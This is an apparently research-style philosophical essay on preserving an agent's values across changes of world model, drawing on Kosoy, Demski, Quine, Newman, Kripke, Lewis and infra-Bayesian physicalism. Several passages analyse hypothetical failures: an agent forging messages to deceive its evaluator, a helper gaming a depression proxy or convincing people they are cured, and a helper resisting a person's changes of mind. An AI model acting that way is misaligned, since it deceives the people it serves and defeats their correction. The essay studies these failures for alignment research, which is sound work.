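Kosoy excludes undetectable rewards because no agent could learn to pursue them. In Example 1 of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, two hypotheses predict the same observations but have opposite optimal actions, so experience could never reduce the agent's regret.

This problem can arise only if the two hypotheses differ in meaning. If they meant the same thing, someone who knew which was true would know nothing extra, and there would be no regret. A verificationist could reply that the regret is an artefact of arbitrary labels, but then there is nothing the agent fails to learn, so a failure to learn can't be the reason for excluding the reward. The claim about learning therefore does not entail the claim about meaning.

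It also doesn't entail the claim about reasonable concern. If one hypothesis is more likely than the other, an agent that cares about the reward has a good reason to take the action that is best under that hypothesis, even though it will never find out whether it was right. Designers who allow such rewards give up any guarantee that the agent will learn and have to rely on its prior probabilities, because experience cannot correct a bad prior about the reward.

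The claim about concern also has counterexamples. A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* imagines a sealed box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside could detect this, yet the reader strongly prefers that it not happen, and most people would surely agree. One good reply is that the person in the box can detect it, but this changes the claim. The claim becomes that caring about a difference is unreasonable only if nobody, including whoever it affects, could notice it.

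The narrower claim is plausible, but it excludes very little. It would exclude the question of which duplicate ring is the original. The problem with valuing the happiness of ghosts is that ghosts probably don't exist, but the claim would not exclude their happiness, since a ghost would presumably notice whether it was happy.

### Invisible things that follow from tested theories

Yudkowsky's essay offers a way to decide which unobservable things to believe in. The spaceship that has gone out of contact belongs to what he calls the implied invisible, because well-tested laws imply that it still exists. An unseen speck of dust hit by a photon fired into empty space would belong to the additional invisible, because nothing we have tested implies that the dust exists.

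The argument depends on measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of its laws, not by the number of things it contains. A theory in which photons vanish once they are out of reach needs an extra rule. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, a rule that takes 20 bits to state makes the theory about a million times less likely. Extra photons don't lengthen the description if they obey laws the theory already contains.

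An agent can therefore use simplicity to choose between models that make the same predictions. If its only data are one message and the weather, the model without a patient is simpler. But if it also has records of other hospitals, where such messages report on real people, the model without a patient needs a special exception for this message, which it says came from a coin flip. An agent that chooses the simplest model that accounts for all these records will probably choose one that includes the patient.

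*This Territory Does Not Exist* objects that the simplicity of a map implies nothing about the world. We may prefer simple laws only because they predict well, in which case believing that they also describe unseen things is an extra assumption. Bas van Fraassen's position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, is more moderate. He accepts that statements about unobservable particles are meaningful, but argues that one can use a theory while remaining agnostic about them. An engineer choosing a life-support system for passengers who will soon be out of contact can't be so neutral, because the choice depends on how likely the passengers are to go on existing. The engineer can already estimate this from ordinary laws.

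### Theories that agree about every observation

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, rejected the idea that each meaningful statement can be rewritten in terms of immediate experience. He argued that statements can be tested against experience only as parts of a larger body of theory. The statement "the patient recovered" therefore implies no particular observations by itself, because what we should expect to see also depends on our beliefs about hospitals, messages and clerks.

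Whole theories may also agree on every possible observation. *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (Quine, 1975) gives the example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new theory seems to contradict the old one, but a translator can reconcile them by swapping the words back. Equivalent theories are a more serious problem if no change of vocabulary reconciles them. Lorentz's theory of moving bodies included an ether with a state of rest that no experiment could detect, while Einstein's makes the same predictions without an ether. Taken literally, the two theories disagree about what exists, though a verificationist would say that they differ only in wording.

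Wentworth and Lorell present natural latents as an answer to the indeterminacy Quine made famous. Their theorem identifies variables that equivalent models must share if its conditions hold. But it does not show that variables found in only one model are unreal.

Structural realists hold that the reliable part of a scientific theory is its structure, meaning how things are related, whatever the things are. John Worrall's 1989 example is the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's, in which the ether disappeared but much of the mathematics survived. An agent might hope to carry its values from one world model to another in the same way. In 1928, Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's version of structural realism. If any collection of objects counts as a property, then any large enough group of things has any structure one likes, and a claim about structure alone establishes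 little more than how many things there are.

Suppose that five of ten patients have favourable reports, and a theory adds that exactly five patients have recovered, four of whom have favourable reports. If we replace "have recovered" with "have some property", any group of four patients with favourable reports and one without fits the theory, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 candidate groups. A utility function that counts recoveries equals 5 for all of them. But if the agent cares about one particular patient with a favourable report, that patient belongs to only 20 of the groups, and the structure doesn't determine which group actually recovered.

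*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against taking the objection to mean that the structural version of a theory specifies only how many things there are. That version must also get the observations right. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013), it is true exactly when the original theory has a model that is correct about what we observe and contains a suitable number of unobservable things.

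The objection does not apply to causal states, because each one is linked to a distribution over observables that both models share. It does apply to a latent variable that an agent matches only by its pattern of relations, as the tied hidden states in the first example showed. Newman's argument therefore gives the verificationist some support, because if structure is all we can know about unobservable things, it gives a value very little to refer to.

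Structural realists have replies to Newman's objection. Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman fails to show that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* On the first, our knowledge amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, we know how things are related but not which thing is which, and that is far from trivial. Even this second kind of knowledge would not be enough for someone who cares about a particular patient.

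### Reference through causes

Causal theories of reference offer another way to determine what a value is about. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, and that later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones. These later speakers can refer to a person even if most of what they believe about that person is false.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam argued that "water" on Earth already referred only to Earth's liquid. If he was right, people can refer to something without being able to distinguish it from everything else. A modern chemist could tell the liquids apart, though, so the example does not show that people can refer to differences that nobody could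 ever detect.

On a causal theory of reference, the canonical target of translation is whatever caused the agent's concept. The observer's concern is about the patient because the patient's condition helped cause the message, and this remains true if the observer adopts a model without a patient. The theory therefore implies that the new model omits something the observer values, which comparing the models' predictions can't show.

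A causal account of reference may not pick out a unique target. The causal chain behind the message includes the patient, a clerk and a printer, so something else has to determine which of them the concern is about. The account may also make reference too easy. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that "ether" referred to whatever caused the phenomena that led physicists to introduce the word. Larry Laudan objected that every such term would then refer to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Newton would have been talking about curved spacetime whenever he discussed falling bodies. An agent that translated its goals this way would always find a target, even when it should conclude that there is none.

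The agent also has to know what caused its concept. If two models make the same predictions but give the message different causes, the theory may determine a single correct translation that the agent cannot identify.

### Reference through naturalness

Putnam later turned an argument much like Newman's against his own earlier view. He argued that if we add the sentence "words refer to their causes" to our theory, someone can reinterpret it as freely as any other sentence. David Lewis replied in 1984 that if words do refer to their causes, an interpretation that ignores causes is wrong, whatever sentences our theory contains.

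Lewis himself proposed that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them resemble one another in ways that matter to how the world works. On his view, a word refers to the candidate property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. If one of the 25 groups contains the people whose bodies have healed, "recovered" refers to having healed, and the other 24 groups are arbitrary lists.

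The canonical target is then the most natural property that fits the agent's old concept well enough. But several properties may be about equally good, such as a meaning of "carbon atom" that includes carbon-14 and one that excludes it. There is also no agreed way to trade naturalness against fit. Lewis suggested that a property is more natural when it has a shorter definition in terms of the most basic natural properties. This resembles Kosoy's option of choosing the extension of a reward that has the shortest description, but an agent would first have to know which properties are basic.

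Natural latents do not solve this problem. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how it relates to a chosen set of observables, and in the earlier example the clerk's note was a natural latent but the patient's recovery was not.

### Absolute rest

The verificationist's best example is absolute rest. Newton believed that every object is either moving or at rest in absolute space. His laws provide no way to tell which, because adding the same constant velocity to everything leaves all distances and forces unchanged. If an agent wanted to keep a statue at absolute rest and then adopted a model with no such state, dropping the goal would seem right.

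Schlick's principle does not clearly support this. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, which would have given physicists a standard of rest. They found no such motion, but they might have if the laws of light had been different. Schlick allowed tests that would work only under different laws, so absolute rest seems to count as meaningful.

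A verificationist could instead count only observations that the laws of nature permit, no matter who makes them. Values could then refer to the patient's recovery, because the patient can notice it, but not to absolute rest, which no one can observe. However, this test can't help an agent choose between a model with a patient and one without, because the models differ on whether there is anyone to notice the recovery.

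The two cases differ more clearly in how removing the distinction affects the rest of the theory. Newton's laws treat all constant velocities alike, so they are simpler without absolute rest and explain just as much. Medicine distinguishes sick bodies from healthy ones, so removing the patient either leaves the message unexplained or requires an exception to what the agent knows about hospitals.

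The cases also differ in whether the agent can act on the goal. Someone who still wanted the statue to be at absolute rest would have no reason to think one constant velocity more likely than another to be absolute rest. Pushing the statue would not change the expected utility, so the goal would not affect any choice. A donation makes the patient's recovery much more likely, so discarding the goal of recovery changes what the agent should do.

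| Distinction | Who could notice it | Does the simplest theory of all the evidence include it? | Can the agent make the outcome it wants likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient recovered | The patient and the nurses | Yes | Yes, by donating |
| Whether passengers beyond contact survive | The passengers | Yes | Yes, by choosing the better life-support system |
| Whether a painting is the original, once all records are lost | Nobody | Yes, as part of the past | Yes, but only by acting before the records are lost |
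| Which of two exact duplicates is the original | Nobody | No | No |
| Whether a statue is at absolute rest | Nobody | No | No |

Zombies are harder to place in the table because people who think experience goes beyond the physical facts deny that a purely physical theory accounts for all the evidence.

An agent that gives up a distinction may still get some of what it wanted from it. Suppose a couple, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to light candles at the same moment when the planets are ten light-minutes apart. If they light them at the same time by clocks synchronised between the planets, travellers flying from one planet to the other at a tenth of the speed of light will measure the lightings as about a minute apart. No experiment shows that either description is the true one, so a wish for absolute simultaneity refers to nothing in Einstein's theory. But the couple probably wanted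 only to share the moment, and they could do that by agreeing to use the synchronised clocks.

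## Keeping distinctions that the minimal state drops

The couple with the candles could still get what they wanted after giving up absolute simultaneity, but an observer who gives up the distant patient cannot. If a utility function fails the factoring test and no larger prediction target fixes the failure, the agent has to keep the missing distinction outside the minimal state. Every way of doing this relies on something other than predictions, which brings back some of the ambiguity that the minimal state removed.

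### Storing what the state leaves out

The agent can keep the minimal state S and store one more number beside it, the expected utility given the whole history:

R = E[U | H]

In the patient example, with only weather left to forecast, R is 0.9 after a favourable message and 0.1 after an unfavourable one. The state alone gives 0.5 in both cases, which loses 0.16 of the variance in utility. The pair (S, R) recovers all of it with one bit of memory. If R can take many values between 0 and 1, the agent can round it to the nearest tenth, which takes at most 3.5 bits and loses at most 0.0025 of the variance.

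Storing only the current value of R is not always enough to update it. Suppose the agent bets on tomorrow's coin toss, and a distant clinic will get any winnings. Whichever side the agent backs, its forecast for the toss is the same and the expected utility is 0.5. After the toss, the expected utility should be 1 or 0, but an agent that stored only the 0.5 cannot tell which, so it must also store the side it backed. In general, the agent must store enough to compute the next value of R from its next action and observation.

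A standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is to run a finite automaton alongside the environment. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes such an automaton, which changes its internal state in response to events and outputs rewards. The reward can depend on the history only through the states of the environment and the automaton. For the golden mean process, an automaton with two states can track the parity of a run of 1s by changing state at every 1 and resetting at every 0. Its states and the two causal states form three reachable combinations, which are the states Odd, Even and B of the parity model.

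An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows probability distributions instead, so a machine could record that a favourable message means a utility of 1 with probability 0.9. If the observer received daily reports until the phone line closed, R would depend on how many more were favourable than unfavourable, which a finite machine cannot track exactly because it cannot count without limit. But a counter that stopped at five in either direction would rarely be far wrong.

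The need for extra memory also arises outside invented examples. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a state made of predictions to reproduce a problem's rewards. A non-trivial number of problems in a well-known public collection don't meet this condition. For such problems, approximating the rewards from the predictions can produce policies that differ from the best ones for the original problem. Baisero and Amato fix this by making the state predict rewards as well as observations.

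All these methods take the reward as given. When an agent changes models, it can copy R across, because R is a function of the recorded history, but it cannot work R out from the new model. Suppose the message about the patient is right with probability r instead of 0.9. The patient is as likely to recover as not, so the message is favourable half the time whatever r is, and the weather follows as before. The model without a patient therefore matches the old model's predictions exactly for every r. But R after a favourable message equals r, which could be 0.9, 0.6 or, if the message is usually wrong, 0.1. An agent that lost the value of r could not work out whether a favourable message made recovery more or less likely.

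Copying R leaves no ambiguity about histories that the old model covers, but ambiguity returns when the agent meets a new kind of evidence. If a new instrument picks up a signal from the hospital, and the old model assigns no probabilities to such signals, nothing determines how R should change.

### Keeping the old model as an evaluator

The agent could instead keep the whole old model and use it only to evaluate outcomes. The new model forecasts the results of each action, and the agent translates those results into the old model's terms and uses the old model to calculate expected utility. This takes more memory and computation than storing a single number, but the evaluation can respond to new evidence of a kind the old model covers. For example, a second favourable message, independent of the first, would raise the probability of recovery from 0.9 to about 0.99.

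If the agent passes only predicted observations to the old model, it has an incentive to produce observations that the old model misinterprets. Suppose the message was unfavourable and the agent can forge a favourable one. The old model does not allow for forgeries, so it treats the second message as a new report and raises the probability of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent would give up to 0.4 in utility to send itself a forged message. In the variations on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski warns of the same failure in a helper that tracks the symptoms of depression but has no variable for depression itself. The helper might adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression is gone.

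If the agent withheld forged messages from the evaluator, someone would have to decide which facts in the new model count as evidence about the patient, which is a smaller version of the translation problem.

Demski suggests starting from the person who needs help and asking whether, according to that person's own model, the helper's estimate of depression is robustly correlated with the truth. Correlation with the person's opinion is not enough, because a helper could achieve it by deceiving them. The person can trust the helper's estimate more than their own without sharing the helper's concepts, as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist.

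The new model's estimate Z becomes another observable in the old model. If E[V | Z = z] = z for every value z under the old model, the agent can use z as the expected value of V, even if the two models share no latent variable. But the new model must produce an estimate that is evidence about V under the old model, and a model without a patient may produce none.

There may also be several such estimates. Suppose a person believes that two symptom scores each identify depression correctly in 95% of cases. The two scores can disagree in up to 10% of cases, and a helper looking for easy ways to improve one score may seek out those cases. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a good proxy tends to stop being good once someone optimises it. Demski treats the law as the background to the pointers problem.

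Translation raises further difficulties when the old model belongs to a living person. Nobody can examine a whole world, so an option may look good to the person without being good. The helper therefore needs to know what the person would think after much more reflection. The person's behaviour also does not determine what they value. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that the same behaviour is compatible with values of the opposite sign, even if we prefer simple explanations of it.

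A helper that is unsure of someone's values may also find it easier to change them than to satisfy them. If it is tied to the values the person had when it was switched on, it might resist the person's later changes of mind. If it is tied to the person's current values, it will be as inconsistent over time as the person. Another proposal is for the helper to plan as if it could not influence the person. Demski imagines Sally, whose values the helper serves, and Ben, who is just as easily swayed, hearing the same message in the same room. The helper would plan as if the message could sway only Ben, so its plans might make no sense. An agent that evaluates outcomes with a stored copy of its own old model avoids this trouble, as long as it cannot alter the copy.

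### Learning that there are no ghosts

An old model may be no help in responding to a new finding. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Demski points out that learning there are no ghosts need not be a problem, since no ghost is then unhappy. Also, if the person's model already gives a 1% chance that there are no ghosts, it contains expected utilities for that case, which the person can use.

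The harder case is a person who explains most of their morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, as a way of pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are none, this person could:

- keep the same values and drop the explanation
- drop every value that ghosts explained, and keep only such things as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing
- keep some of those values, perhaps the ones they would have come to hold anyway

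If the old model gave the absence of ghosts a probability of zero, it has no expected utilities for that case, so all three responses are compatible with it. Even if the old model's expected utilities favour one response, the person may not trust an answer they had never thought about. Demski concludes that the person needs philosophical help.

One reader objected that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so most people would go on protecting their families. This is a good reason to keep a value by default. Another reader noted that someone who lights incense for the ghosts might also do it to fit in or because they like incense. Someone who likes incense should go on lighting it, while someone who only wanted to comfort the ghosts has no reason to. The right response therefore depends on why the person valued each thing, which a utility function alone does not record.

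### Assigning utility to events

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions the assumption that utility belongs to complete descriptions of the world. The alternative, which comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, assigns it directly to events such as "the patient recovered". If X and Y cannot both happen, their utilities must satisfy:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

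In the patient example, recovering has utility 1 and not recovering has utility 0, so receiving a favourable message has utility 0.9. There need not be any most detailed events that determine the utilities of the rest. An agent that learns quantum physics can therefore add events about quantum fields and keep the ones about patients, without redefining patients in terms of fields.

In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) give axioms under which a ranking of events matches a ranking by conditional expected utility. But their events are sets of complete states, so the result does not show how to do without such states.

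The averaging rule limits the utilities an agent can assign to new events, but it usually doesn't determine them. Suppose a new model divides favourable messages into two equally common kinds, printed in blue or black ink. The rule requires only that their utilities average 0.9. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, each kind could have any utility from 0.8 to 1. If blue messages make up 5% of favourable messages, their utility could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of recovery after each kind of message would determine the two utilities, but only if the new model still includes recovery.

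In a review of the essay, Kosoy makes the related criticism that a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how their utilities change with evidence. Without that, she thinks, the framework offers at best a hint of how to handle a change of ontology.

Events do help with some preferences about an endless future. Demski considers an agent that gets 10 for pushing a button on any day and −10 for never pushing it. No finite record can show that the agent will never push the button, so no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. But the agent only needs the probability of a push to calculate its expected utility. Suppose it assigns probability 1/4 to first pushing the button on day one, 1/8 to day two, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility starts at 0 and falls to about −7.8 after three days without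 a push.

Kosoy replies that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. If the button is pushed only when a randomly chosen program halts, no method can calculate the probability that it is ever pushed.

### Valuing computations

Another way to avoid translation is to define utility over something that every physical theory can share. Kosoy and Appel (2021) use computations for this purpose in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their agent cares about which programs the universe runs, not about atoms or fields. If the agent values people, the relevant programs might be the ones that constitute people's minds.

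Let Γ be the set of possible combinations of results for all the programs under consideration. In one combination 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. A hypothesis combines beliefs about Γ with beliefs about the physical world, which it can describe in any terms. A formula called the bridge transform determines which results make a physical difference by producing sets α of combinations that the physical facts do not distinguish. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every combination in α, something in the universe depends on that product, and the program that computes it counts as running. If the product varies within α, the program does not fully run.

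The agent then discards the physical description and evaluates only the results and α. A reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* asked what the physical states add if the agent's losses ignore them. The physical states let each hypothesis describe physics in its own way, while the utility function is defined in terms that all hypotheses share.

This allows an agent to value things it will never observe. Suppose the unknown result of a program determines whether the patient recovers. If a hypothesis describes only the message, a favourable message has probability 0.9 under one result and 0.1 under the other. The two distributions overlap by 0.2, so by Kosoy and Appel's theorem the program fails to run with probability at most 0.2. If the hypothesis also describes the patient's body, the distributions do not overlap and the program certainly runs. In the model without a patient, the message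 does not depend on the program, so the program may not run. The agent can therefore prefer a world where the patient's program runs, but its observations cannot show which of these models is right.

The minimal state also drops the distinction between a brain and a computer running the same program, so the agent cannot value one over the other for its own sake. Hanson and Walker's two tollbooths use different bit encodings for the same count of quarters. Anyone who knows both codes can convert one into the other, so whenever one counting program runs, the other does too. The agent would also lose any preference for circuits with feedback or for people over zombies.

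In the 2021 version, an agent can establish that a program is running but can never rule one out, because a closer look at the physics might reveal it. The agent represents its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel show that it must then act as if running more programs never made things worse. A selfish agent would therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome, and no agent of this kind could prefer an empty world to one full of suffering. They suggest that this might do little damage in practice because such choices should be rare, but that is little comfort to someone whose main concern is preventing suffering.

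*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with a new bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the physics allows. An agent can then believe that a program is not running, or want it not to run. But learning more no longer just narrows down what the agent believes. In one example, an agent that knows nothing about a program's result concludes that nothing physical depends on that result. If the agent becomes certain of the result, it concludes that the program is running.

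*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, so there is no guarantee yet that such an agent would learn to pursue its goals. Someone also has to choose the programs. Kosoy and Appel note that diamond could be defined through classical chemistry or quantum mechanics, and that the two definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others. Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. The utility function no longer has to be translated again for each physical theory, but its first translation into programs can still be ambiguous.

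### Choosing a method

An agent can combine these methods, for instance by storing a number for one value and using programs to define another. The best choice depends on why the minimal state dropped the distinction.

| What the agent values | Suitable method | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| A fact it has evidence about, but which no longer affects any forecast | Store the expected utility | How to revise it after unfamiliar evidence |
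| Something a better model breaks into parts, such as depression | Use the old model to decide which estimates to trust | Which trusted estimate to use |
| Whether something ever happens in an endless future | Assign utility to events | The utilities of newly distinguished events |
| The lives of people it can never observe | Value the programs that make up their minds | Which programs those are, and whether they run |
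| Experience that could vary while all physical facts stayed the same | Store the old model's probabilities | The probabilities, which no evidence can correct |
| Which of two exact duplicates is the original | Store the label, or give up the preference | Which duplicate gets the label |
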